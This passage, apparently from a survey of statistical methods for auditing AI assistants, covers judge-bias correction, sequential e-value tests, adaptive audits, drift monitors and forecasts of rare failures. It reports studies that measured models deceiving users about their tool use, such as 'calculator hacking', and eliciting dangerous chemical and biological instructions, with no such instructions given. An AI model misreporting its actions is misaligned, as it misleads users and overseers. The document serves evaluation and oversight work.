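2. A computer draws a random subset, say 400, and experts grade it without seeing the judge's grades.
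3. The tester subtracts the experts' failure rate on the subset from the judge's failure rate on the same subset. The difference estimates the judge's average bias.
4. The tester subtracts that bias from the judge's failure rate on the other 10,000 answers.

In the example, the judge failed 37 of the 400 answers (9.25%) and the experts failed 20 (5%), so the bias is 4.25 points. Subtracting it from the judge's 9.25% on the remaining answers gives 5%. The variance is

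O(1 − O)/n + Var(judge's grade − expert's grade)/m,

where m is the size of the subset. The difference between the two grades is zero whenever they agree, so with a good judge it varies little and a small subset is enough.

A tuned version, called PPI++, gives the judge's grades a weight λ:

experts' rate + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the subset).

Setting λ = 1 gives the simple method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's grades. The best value in the example is about 0.46. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that with the best λ and pass/fail grades, no other method is more precise in large samples unless it makes further assumptions. They also prove that even the simple method has a lower variance than the correction formula. The table gives 95% margins for a true failure rate of 5%, with 400 expert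 grades and 10,000 further answers that only the judge grades.

| Method | Judge with 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | Judge with 95% sensitivity, 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' grades alone | ±2.1 points | ±2.1 points |
| Correction formula | ±2.7 | ±1.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.3 | ±1.2 |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | ±1.7 | ±1.1 |

With the weaker judge, the tuned method is as precise as about 660 expert grades alone, so it saves roughly 40% of the experts' work. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the assistant it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of expert grades by more than half. This limit applies here because the weaker judge grades 94.75% of the answers correctly and the assistant answers 95% correctly. Dorner and his coauthors found even smaller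 savings in their experiments. The limit matters most for the newest assistants, which may be more capable than any available judge.

### Testing whether failures stay below a limit

Sometimes the tester needs to decide whether an assistant's failure rate is below a limit, such as 10%, rather than estimate it. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts this limit into the failure rate the judge would report. If the true rate were exactly 10%, the judge in the example would fail 5% + 0.85 × 10% = 13.5% of answers. The test then lowers this threshold to allow for chance in both the judge's grades and the estimates of its error rates. With the same 400 expert grades and 10,000 judged answers, the threshold drops to about 11.4%. The observed rate of 9.25% is lower, so the assistant passes.

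The test is meant to ensure that an assistant with a failure rate of 10% or more passes at most 5% of audits. Feng and colleagues call this a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the samples grow. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when failures are very rare or the expert sample is tiny, and suggest that exact binomial methods might help.

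They also derive when the test is more likely to approve a good assistant than a test based on the expert grades alone. If α is the limit, this happens in large samples when

(Se + Sp − 1)² > [α² × Se(1 − Se)/F + (1 − α)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/(1 − F)] / (F(1 − F)).

For the judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the left side is 0.72 and the right side is 1.23, so the tester should use the expert grades alone. The better judge in the table meets the condition, with 0.88 on the left and 0.38 on the right.

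In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, tests based on prediction-powered inference usually had more power than the new test. Feng and colleagues accept this loss because their method shows how the result depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which helps a tester choose a judge. The tester needs a separate set of expert grades for that choice, because someone who tries several judges on the same 400 answers and keeps the best one will approve bad assistants too often.

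### Choosing which answers experts check

When experts check a random subset of answers, they spend much of their time on answers whose grade was never in doubt. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that directs more checks to the doubtful answers while keeping the estimate unbiased. As each answer arrives, one or more model judges grade it. A statistical model trained on earlier expert grades converts their output into a predicted probability of failure, m. The method then sends the answer to an expert with probability π, which is higher when the expert's grade is harder to predict but never falls below a fixed minimum.

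An unchecked answer gets the score m. A checked answer gets

m + (expert's grade − m)/π,

where the grade is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Suppose m is 0.2 and π is 0.25. If the answer is really wrong, its score is 3.4 with probability 25% and 0.2 with probability 75%, which averages 1. If it is right, the two scores are −0.6 and 0.2, which average 0. The average score is correct whatever the value of m, so a biased judge can make the interval wider but cannot make it invalid.

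Gao and colleagues compute the interval using a series of bets like those in *CITE*. They bet against every possible failure rate and rule out a rate once the stake bet against it has grown twentyfold. The resulting 95% interval stays valid however often the tester checks it, so the tester can stop paying experts as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

The researchers tested this on Chatbot Arena by estimating how often a DeepSeek model picks the same winner as the human voter. To get an interval ten points wide, their method needed about 870 human labels on average, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. In a simulation, their way of choosing answers needed about 10% fewer labels than random checking. Sending experts the answers on which the model judges disagreed most worked much worse than random checking. The method assumes that the human grades are correct and that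 the population of answers does not change during the audit.

### Disagreement between judges and shared bias

Testers who cannot afford many expert grades often use several model judges instead. In Messing's safety test, differences in the three judges' overall strictness contributed 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Disagreement about particular answers contributed another 16.7%, and differences in how the wording of the instructions affected their grades contributed 12.4%. Together these three sources made up 73%, and between 68 and 83% when Messing left out any one judge.

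Averaging over more judges reduces all three. Compared with one judge and one wording, using three of each cut the projected standard error by 49% but took nine times as many judge calls. Adding two more wordings and running every combination eight times cut it by only another 5%, with 120 times as many calls as the original setup. On Chatbot Arena, averaging over three judges and five wordings raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges gave scores from 1 to 5. When they picked the better answer instead, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%.

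Averaging over many judges gives a more stable number, but that number is correct only if the judges' errors cancel. If every judge relies on the old swimming pool timetable, they will all mark the wrong closing time as correct, and adding another such judge will not help. Messing's method cannot detect this shared bias because it produces no disagreement. He notes that finding the most accurate judge requires answers whose correct grade is already known.

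*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly judges' errors are correlated. Nine models from seven companies labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label for each pair was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so by the design-effect formula nine judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

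All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the pairs, and when all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or combining them in other established ways, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Kohli deliberately included many pairs that divided the human annotators, so these error rates are higher than they would be for clear-cut questions, and some of the choices counted as errors are ones that many people also made.

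### When experts disagree

The methods above assume the experts' grades are correct, so mistakes in those grades carry over into the results. If experts miss 5% of real failures and reject 1% of good answers, prediction-powered inference will converge to a failure rate of 5.7% when the true rate is 5%. A tester can measure part of this problem by having two experts grade some of the same answers independently. If they disagree because the grading rule is vague, the tester can rewrite the rule and have them grade again. Comparing their grades won't reveal mistakes that both experts make.

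Some questions, such as how to word a difficult letter or whether a business plan is sensible, have no single correct answer, and competent experts will continue to disagree about them. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts grade models' work on tasks for business executives, acknowledges that another group of graders would have produced different numbers. The tester must then specify whose opinions count and how to combine them. Suppose 30% of doctors would reject each of an assistant's answers. The failure rate is 0% if an answer fails only when most doctors reject it, but 30% if the rate is defined as the chance that a randomly chosen doctor would reject a randomly chosen answer. Both are legitimate targets, but one expert per answer is enough to estimate only the second.

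Human disagreement also complicates the usual measure of a judge's quality, which is how often it agrees with people. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) reports that GPT-4's preferences in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) matched people's over 80% of the time, about as often as two people agree. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), the much newer GPT-5.2 matched 68.34% of human votes on a different set of chatbot comparisons. The lower rate may reflect closer comparisons and more divided voters rather than a worse judge. Preferences also cannot give a failure rate, since the better of two answers may still be wrong.

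A finer grading scale does not necessarily capture more differences in quality. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* cites a test in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10 but reliably distinguished only three levels, and therefore uses a scale of 0, 1 and 2.

### When the correction fails

A correction's accuracy depends on how closely the expert sample matches the audit. Suppose a tester measured the judge's bias as 4.25 points on ordinary questions, where the assistant fails 5% of the time. The tester now audits harder questions, where the assistant fails 20% of the time, and the judge reports 22%, which is 2 points too high. Prediction-powered inference with the old expert sample subtracts 4.25 points and gives 17.75%. The correction formula still gives 20%, because it requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, as they do in this example. Lee and colleagues prefer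 the formula for this reason, despite its wider intervals.

But a judge's sensitivity and specificity can also differ from one assistant to another. Suppose two assistants both fail 5% of the time, but the second writes longer answers, and the judge's specificity drops from 95% to 90% on them. If the tester corrects both results with the judge's error rates on the first assistant, the second appears to fail 10.6% of the time.

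Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case in real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one of the study's two judges scored it 12.7 points lower. Applying the correction formula with one set of error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 on Gemma's answers, where 1 means guessing, and 1.38 on Qwen's. The formula divides by this sum minus 1, so when the sum is close to 1, it greatly magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

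With separate expert samples for the two models, prediction-powered inference estimated that Gemma led by 13 to 15 points, but three of the four intervals excluded the true difference. On mathematics questions, the judges' error rates for the two models were not clearly different, yet the formula with shared error rates showed a significant lead for Qwen even though the models were practically equal. Finding no clear difference between a judge's error rates for two assistants is therefore not enough to justify using shared rates.

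The safest approach is to draw the expert sample at random from the audit's own answers, separately for each assistant, and to draw a new sample for every audit. If the audit oversamples high-stakes questions, the tester should apply the correction within each group of questions before weighting the results. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each assistant, with confidence intervals. He also advises making a weaker claim if the judge is poor, rather than choosing the correction that gives the most favorable result.

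## Audits that choose cases as they go and watch for change

Testers looking for faults rarely stick to a fixed list of questions. If an assistant gives the wrong deadline for confirming a ballot signature, a good tester asks about other deadlines, then other states, and stops once the pattern is clear. But ordinary confidence intervals and significance tests assume that the tester chose the questions and the number of tests without looking at the results.

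### Why stopping when satisfied invalidates a p-value

A p-value is the chance of getting results at least as bad as the observed ones if a claim about the assistant were true. Suppose the claim is that the assistant answers at least 90% of questions correctly, and its true accuracy is exactly 90%. A tester who plans 30 tests, computes one p-value at the end, and rejects the claim if that value is below 5% will wrongly reject it in about 2.6% of audits.

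Now suppose the tester recomputes the p-value after every answer and stops as soon as it falls below 5%. Two failures in the first three answers, or three in the first eight, are enough to reject the claim. The chance of wrongly rejecting it within 30 answers rises to about 11%, and a tester who never stops checking is certain to reject a true claim eventually. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) calls this p-hacking and names it as a key contributor to the reproducibility crisis in science.

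### Betting against the claim

An e-value, the running stake in a series of bets like those in *CITE*, avoids the problem. Here the tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that accuracy is at least 90%. To set the odds, the tester also names an alternative, say an accuracy of 70%. Each result then multiplies the stake by its probability under the alternative divided by its probability under the claim:

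- a failure multiplies the stake by 0.30/0.10 = 3;
- a correct answer multiplies it by 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.78.

If the accuracy is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 ≈ 1, so the bet is fair. If the accuracy is higher, the tester loses on average. A tester who rejects the claim when the stake reaches 20 will reject a true claim at most 5% of the time, no matter how often they look or why they stop. This follows from the same theorem as in *CITE*, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) identifies as Ville's inequality.

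Three failures in a row bring the stake to 27, which is enough to reject the claim. Four failures in nine tests bring it to 3⁴ × 0.78⁵ ≈ 23, which is also enough, but four in ten bring it to only 18. Two failures in three tests, which would have satisfied the tester who kept checking the p-value, bring it to only 7. Testing with an e-value requires stronger evidence, but it lets the tester stop at any time. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that this is the sequential test Abraham Wald published in 1945, without the lower limit at which the tester accepts the claim.

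The choice of alternative affects how quickly the test works. If the assistant's accuracy is 70%, the stake reaches 20 after a little over 20 tests on average. If it is 85%, the claim is still false, but the stake tends to shrink, because this bet tends to increase the stake only when accuracy is below about 81%. The tester can instead estimate the accuracy from the answers so far and use that as the alternative. The guarantee still holds as long as the tester chooses each bet before seeing the next answer.

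### What an adaptive audit can test

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, apply these bets to audits in which testers also choose their cases as they go. Because the testers deliberately pick untypical cases, they cannot test a claim about average accuracy, so the researchers replace it with two competing hypotheses.

The hypothesis is that accuracy meets the required level in every group that makes up at least a stated share of all questions, such as 5%. If the hypothesis is true, every such group offers the tester a fair or losing bet, so the tester can switch from questions about opening hours to questions about ballot deadlines after any answer. The tester must choose the group before seeing the next answer and draw the question from it at random. Hand-picking the question most likely to fail would break the guarantee,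 because a group can meet the threshold and still contain a few questions that the assistant always gets wrong.

The hypothesis is stricter than it sounds because any collection of questions counts as a group, even if they have nothing in common. The earlier assistant A always fails the same 5% of questions, so those questions form a group with zero accuracy. Assistant B has a 5% chance of failing each question, so it is 95% accurate in every group. If the accuracy threshold is 90% and a group must contain at least 5% of the questions, stable errors on just over 0.5% of all questions make the hypothesis false. A rejection is therefore most useful when the questions found by the search share a recognizable topic.

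The auditor's hypothesis is that the tester's search will find a failing group within a fixed budget of cases and will keep choosing failing groups after that. The assistant passes the audit if the test rejects this hypothesis. The test can begin only when the tester has used up the budget, because a search that has found nothing so far may succeed on the next case. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test has more than a 5% chance of rejecting the hypothesis before then.

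After that point, the tester also bets in the opposite direction. With a required accuracy of 90% and an alternative of 95%, each correct answer multiplies the second stake by 1.056 and each failure halves it. The stake reaches 20 after 56 correct answers in a row, and each failure adds about 13 to the number of correct answers needed. An assistant can therefore fail the audit after three answers but needs dozens to pass. The two hypotheses cannot both be true, so the total chance of wrongly rejecting one is still at most 5%. If neither stake reaches 20 before the tester runs out of cases, the audit is inconclusive.

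A pass shows only that at least one of the groups the search chose after using up its budget met the threshold. This is reassuring only if the search would have found a failing group had one existed. Zhou and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows, provided the search is certain to converge eventually on a failing group if one exists. They warn against claiming that the system is robust everywhere if the search lacks this guarantee.

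### A simulation and a test on clinical notes

To see how much the search matters, the researchers simulated a flawed system on GPQA, the full set of 448 science questions from which GPQA Diamond comes. They didn't run a real model. They assigned each combination of subject and educational level a chance of a correct answer, with a required accuracy of 85%. Biology and physics always met it. Chemistry, with 187 questions, varied:

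| Simulated weakness | Accuracy in chemistry |
|---|---|
| Large | 25–40% |
| Medium | 50–75% |
| Small | 60–77% |
| None | 92–96% |

The researchers ran 100 audits per setting, each with up to 250 cases. Some audits followed a plan, either sampling evenly across the known groups or using a model of the system's errors trained beforehand on 30 extra cases. In the adaptive audits, a small neural network learned from each graded answer which questions the system was likely to fail, without using subject labels. As a benchmark, the researchers also ran an audit with the location of the weakness provided from the start.

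The adaptive audits found the weakness much more often than the planned ones. The planned audits often passed the flawed system, which accurately reflected what their own searches had found but could easily mislead a reader. The audit that started with knowledge of the weak spot could reject the model's hypothesis after 15 to 25 cases, so a tester with good prior knowledge may need very few. When there was no weakness, no method falsely reported one, and every method usually passed the system. The adaptive audits took longer to pass it because they were better at finding the hardest questions.

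The most successful bet used a running estimate of accuracy and allowed for a slow start. Suppose a search gets 20 correct answers before it reaches a weak spot. With the 90% and 70% odds, the stake has shrunk to 0.007 of its original size, and it would take eight straight failures to bring it to 20 times that size. If the tester had set aside 5% of the original stake for a bet starting at test 21, six failures would be enough. The method splits the stake among all possible starting points, since nobody knows when the search will reach a weak spot.

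The second experiment used real errors from a language-model system that had extracted information from 81 clinical notes in 28 categories, such as housing, substance use and mental health. This gave 2,268 results to compare with human annotations. The system agreed with the annotators 88% of the time, but agreement varied by category, from 58% for judging whether a patient was high priority to 100%. Agreement was also poor for listing the patient's contacts (68%). Eleven of the 28 categories fell below a required accuracy of 83%.

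The researchers replayed the audit 40 times, with up to 400 comparisons each. The adaptive search used the text of the notes and the category definitions, with no information about which categories were weak. It sampled categories with low agreement more often (rank correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency of −0.84). Audits using the bet that had worked best in the simulation again found failures most often and with the fewest cases, except for an audit that was given the poor categories in advance.

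These audits show that a weak spot exists, but they do not estimate the average failure rate. A search that draws most of its cases from patient contacts will record a disagreement rate far above the system's overall 12%. Estimating an average requires known selection probabilities. Even with them, uniform sampling sometimes beat adaptive choice in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026), which gives intervals for an average that stay valid under early stopping. The bets also treat every grade as correct, so a judge that rejects good answers can make a sound assistant appear to have a weak spot.

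### Comparing an old version with a new one

When a company updates an assistant, the tester only needs to know whether it has become worse. If the old version is still available, the most direct test is to ask both versions the same questions. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend an exact form of McNemar's test, which ignores every question on which the versions get the same grade. If the update made no difference to accuracy, each remaining question is equally likely to favor either version.

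Suppose the old version gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and the new one 780. If the scores are treated as coming from two separate samples, they differ by only about 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be chance. But suppose the two versions' grades differ on just 60 questions, with 40 lost and 20 gained by the new version. If the versions were equally good, losses and gains would be equally likely, and at least 40 of the 60 changes would be losses only 0.7% of the time, so the decline is probably real. If the grades had differed on 200 questions, with 110 lost and 90 gained, the score would have dropped by the same amount, but the p-value would be about 9%.

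Changed grades alone don't show that a model has become less accurate. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon ran Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, on 25,282 questions. Repeating the run, or changing only the serving software or hardware, altered 1.3 to 2.8% of the grades without a significant loss of accuracy. Two versions that used lower-precision arithmetic each altered about 9% of the grades, but only one was less accurate than the original, by 0.79 points (p = 0.00002).

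They also report detecting a drop of only 0.3 points in a larger model. That evidence is weaker, since the p-value was 0.025 and the study made 17 such comparisons with three tests each. But pairing clearly helps, since ignoring it would make the standard error about 2.2 times too large for typical values in their experiments. Testers can save money by removing questions whose grades never change. In one large benchmark, nearly half of the questions got the same grade in all ten runs with some randomness, and removing them kept 86 to 89% of the changes that two real modifications caused. The shortened test is good for detecting a decline but no longer measures accuracy on the full benchmark.

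A developer often already has grades for the old version from choosing it as the best of several candidates. Reusing them means running only the new version, so 256 new answers provide 256 pairs instead of 128. However, the old version's score is likely to be too high, because a candidate chosen for its high score tends to have been lucky. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that this luck makes the update look worse by comparison, so it does not cause false approvals. The paper proves that the exact test approves a useless or harmful update at most 5% of the time if the developer fixed the plan for training each update before seeing those grades.

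In a trial with 48 updates to a model that classifies banking questions, their method approved 22 of the 24 updates designed to help and none of the 24 designed to harm. A comparable audit that used only new questions approved 21 and none. The main saving came from stopping early, at 96 of the 256 planned answers on average, compared with 48. Stopping this way is harmless even with a p-value, because the audit ends only when the remaining answers could not change the verdict.

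The exact calculation matters when few grades change. If only three change and all favor the new version, the result counts as an improvement under the normal approximation, even though three coin tosses all come up heads 12.5% of the time. The exact test requires at least five changes when all are in the same direction. A 5% limit on the chance of approving a useless update applies to one update, not a series. A developer who independently tests 20 useless updates has up to a 64% chance of approving at least one.

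### Watching for change between updates

To notice unannounced changes, a tester has to keep testing, which again means checking the results many times. The bets from the adaptive audit also work here. Suppose a bank's assistant normally fails on 2% of questions, and the bank wants to know quickly if this rises to 6%. The bank grades randomly chosen answers. Each failure multiplies the stake by 3, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.94/0.98 ≈ 0.96. If the bank starts the bet just after an update that raised the failure rate to 6%, the stake reaches 20 after about 125 answers on average.

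If the update comes later, this simple bet reacts very slowly. After 1,000 answers at the normal rate, the stake has typically shrunk to less than a hundred-millionth of its starting value, and it would then take over 800 more answers to raise an alarm. Monitoring systems therefore start a new bet with every answer and add up the stakes. Even when nothing has changed, this total grows by about 1 per answer on average, so a false alarm will eventually come, but the tester can still control the average wait for one. With a threshold of 1,000, that wait is at least 1,000 answers.

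*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that a regulator could use to check that a company is still running the approved version of a model. The test sends the same prompts to the approved version and the one now running, and scores each response, for example for toxicity. It trains a small neural network on the earlier scores to learn how the versions differ, then uses the network to bet on the next batch. The regulator can set a tolerance so that the test ignores small differences.

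With the tolerance set to zero, the researchers compared three small open models with copies whose safety training they had removed. For Llama3-8B, the test detected even the copies closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 responses, and it needed fewer responses for larger differences. When the two versions were identical, it raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time.

Often the old version is no longer available, and the tester has only a stream of new texts and some examples from before. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) designed a monitor for this case in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*. Before each new text arrives, the monitor uses the earlier ones to form a hypothesis about what has changed, such as "the notes are shorter", and bets on it. The bet wins or loses depending on how well the new text fits the hypothesis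 compared with the old examples. The guarantee about false alarms is exact only as the set of old examples becomes very large, but in the experiments 30 examples were enough to keep false alarms under control.

The researchers tried it on AI-drafted clinical notes from a San Francisco hospital group, along with the doctors' edits, from the 60 days before and after a known model update. Monitors that could revise their guesses detected the update much faster than monitors that tracked one fixed measure. A version that expressed its guesses as plain-English questions also helped explain the alarm: doctors had become less likely to restructure the drafts or delete unnecessary material. The update had improved the notes, as many doctors confirmed. An alarm shows only that something has changed, so someone still has to check whether the answers have become worse.

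### Checking a random share of what would otherwise go unchecked

A monitor can also miss a serious change because it covers the wrong cases. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, simulated a company that uses a set of test questions to decide which changes to its assistant to release. The company releases a change immediately if it raises the test score by about 3 points or more, and drops it if it lowers the score by that much. It runs an A/B test on the remaining changes, giving each one to a random group of users and comparing their results with other users' results.

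The company considers 150 changes in each period and releases about 19 of them without an A/B test. It expects at most 10% of these to bring users no benefit. In the seventh period, improvements of more than 2 points on the test stop bringing users any further benefit. The share of releases that don't help then rises to 31%, or about six per period, while the test scores look the same as before.

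Schultzberg compared two ways of detecting the break. The first monitors the A/B tests that the company already runs. It detected the break in only 1.7% of simulated runs and gave a false alarm beforehand in 4.7%. Those A/B tests mostly cover changes with modest scores, for which the link had hardly altered. The second runs A/B tests on a random 40% of the changes that the company would otherwise release on test scores alone, or about eight per period. It detected the break in 96% of runs, with a median delay of 3.5 periods, and gave a false alarm beforehand in 2.5%. Over the rest of the simulation, the number of unhelpful releases fell from 59 to 23 per run.

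Schultzberg leaves the best general rate open; a share lower than 40% would also reveal the break but would take longer. The ordinary A/B tests were also poorly suited to detecting the kind of break simulated, but the same problem can arise when a company grades an assistant's answers. If experts check only the answers that look doubtful, they will not notice when confident answers start to go wrong, unless they also check a random sample of those.

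## What limits an audit in practice

### Very rare failures

An assistant that answers a million questions a day and fails on one in 10,000 gives 100 wrong answers a day. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a tester needs 29,956 independent tests without a failure to put an upper 95% bound of one in 10,000 on the failure rate. If an expert takes ten minutes per answer and charges $60 an hour, grading all the answers costs about $300,000.

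Even a very good assistant will often miss this target. One that fails once in 20,000 answers, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing every test. To have a 90% chance, it would need a failure rate of about one in 284,000. The tester can decide in advance to allow one failure, but establishing the same bound then requires about 47,400 tests.

A model judge can cut the cost by grading every answer first, so experts check only the answers it rejects. The last column below assumes a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It includes 11% more tests to make up for the failures the judge misses, and leaves out the cost of running the assistant and the judge.

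| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean tests needed | Cost if experts grade everything | Cost if experts check only rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $3,000 | $170 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $30,000 | $1,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $300,000 | $17,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | $3 million | $170,000 |

The saving depends on how well the judge catches rare failures, which is hard to measure. If the failure rate is one in 10,000, a random sample of 400 expert-graded answers has a 96% chance of containing no failures. The tester can write wrong answers and mix them in, but these may be easier for the judge to catch than real failures.

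Testers can save even more if they know which questions can produce a failure. Suppose 1% of an assistant's questions are about medicine doses, and the tester wants to show that it gives dangerous dosing advice in fewer than one in 10,000 answers overall. The tester only needs to show that the rate is below 1% among the dose questions, which takes 299 tests with no failures and $3,000 of grading.

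### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A passed test can still have come close to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast failures that a small test is unlikely to contain. The method has four steps:

1. Draw a random set of prompts, say 1,000, and measure the chance p that each one produces the unwanted behavior.
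2. Keep the ten prompts with the highest p and compute −ln p for each.
3. Fit a line to these values. Under fairly general conditions, −ln p shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in real use.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If p is that chance, −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a chance of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

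The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on older Claude models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000.

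The method's forecasts were sometimes very far off. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of more than 3,000. About a third of all forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

Most of these forecasts were about the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which the researchers could compute from the model in a single pass. Outsiders usually have to estimate p by repeated sampling. When Jones and colleagues did this themselves on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million answers in total. In three quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 50%.

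The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones, although people who want harmful answers adapt their prompts to the model. Jones and colleagues also never tested it on deployments more than a thousand times larger than the test. The method suits intermittent failures much better than stable errors because it needs near misses to extrapolate from. For example, an assistant with an old swimming pool timetable always gets that pool's closing time wrong but may have no trouble with the other questions. A sample without that question would then contain no near misses.

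Developers with access to their own logs can examine more answers and rely less on extrapolation. In 2026, OpenAI researchers had a model grade about 100,000 answers per assistant, which gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of a behavior that occurs in 0.003% of answers.

### Access to real questions

Both random sampling and extrapolation require questions like the ones people ask in practice. Outside testers rarely have these, because conversations are private and companies usually cannot share them. A developer can use its own logs, and OpenAI has published the most detailed account of doing so.

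Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. They then had a model about to be released write the next answer. A second model graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of tools. After each release, they graded real conversations the same way and compared the rates of misbehavior. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

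Across 60 comparisons, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations usually predicted the direction correctly. For the kinds of misbehavior where a comparison was possible, they predicted 12 of 13 such changes correctly, while OpenAI's usual test, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, predicted 7 correctly.

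In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model responds more safely than its predecessor to challenging requests drawn from real traffic. Such a test compares two models on hard cases, but its failure rate does not apply to ordinary use.

The replay method also failed one test. Before looking at the real rates for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts and predicted that these would be more accurate than assuming every rate would stay the same. The forecasts were not more accurate (p = 0.66). Many rates had hardly changed, which favors the assumption of no change. Among the 11 rates that had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay forecast was closer for 8.

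Even a developer's log is incomplete. The study excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The replay also stops after one answer. The earlier turns come from a conversation with the old model, so the replay can't show how the user would have replied to the new one, though simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary trials. The graders looked for misbehavior, which they could usually recognize from the conversation. An audit of factual accuracy would need a reference answer for every question.

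Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. They had five OpenAI models write a new final answer for each of about 100,000 conversations, then compared the rates of misbehavior with those in real use. For three recent models, the estimates were off by roughly a factor of three on average. Across all five, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate.

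If an estimate of 1% can be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the real rate could be from 0.3% to 3%. That is accurate enough to distinguish common problems from rare ones, but not to certify a rate. Estimates for six kinds of misbehavior connected with long tasks and tools, such as lying about which tools the model had used, had errors about 37 times as large as those for the other kinds. WildChat contains few such tasks, and two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

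A tester who needs longer conversations can recruit people to have them. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a NIST pilot that tried this with seven applications from five organizations. One of its three scenarios was a meal planner. At the level NIST calls field testing, people use an application as they normally would, in conditions meant to resemble real life. Unlike a fixed list of prompts, their follow-up questions respond to what the assistant has just told them. But the organizers still choose the scenarios, so the results do not show how often such conversations occur in real use.

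### The product and the test set-up

OpenAI objected that Full Fact's trial used the API rather than the ChatGPT app, and this objection applies to any audit run through an API. The app has different hidden instructions and search, and it may also remember the user's earlier conversations.

The OpenAI study shows how much such differences can matter. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations then matched real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the test set-up. The set-up accounted for most of the largest errors. If it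 had matched real use perfectly, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

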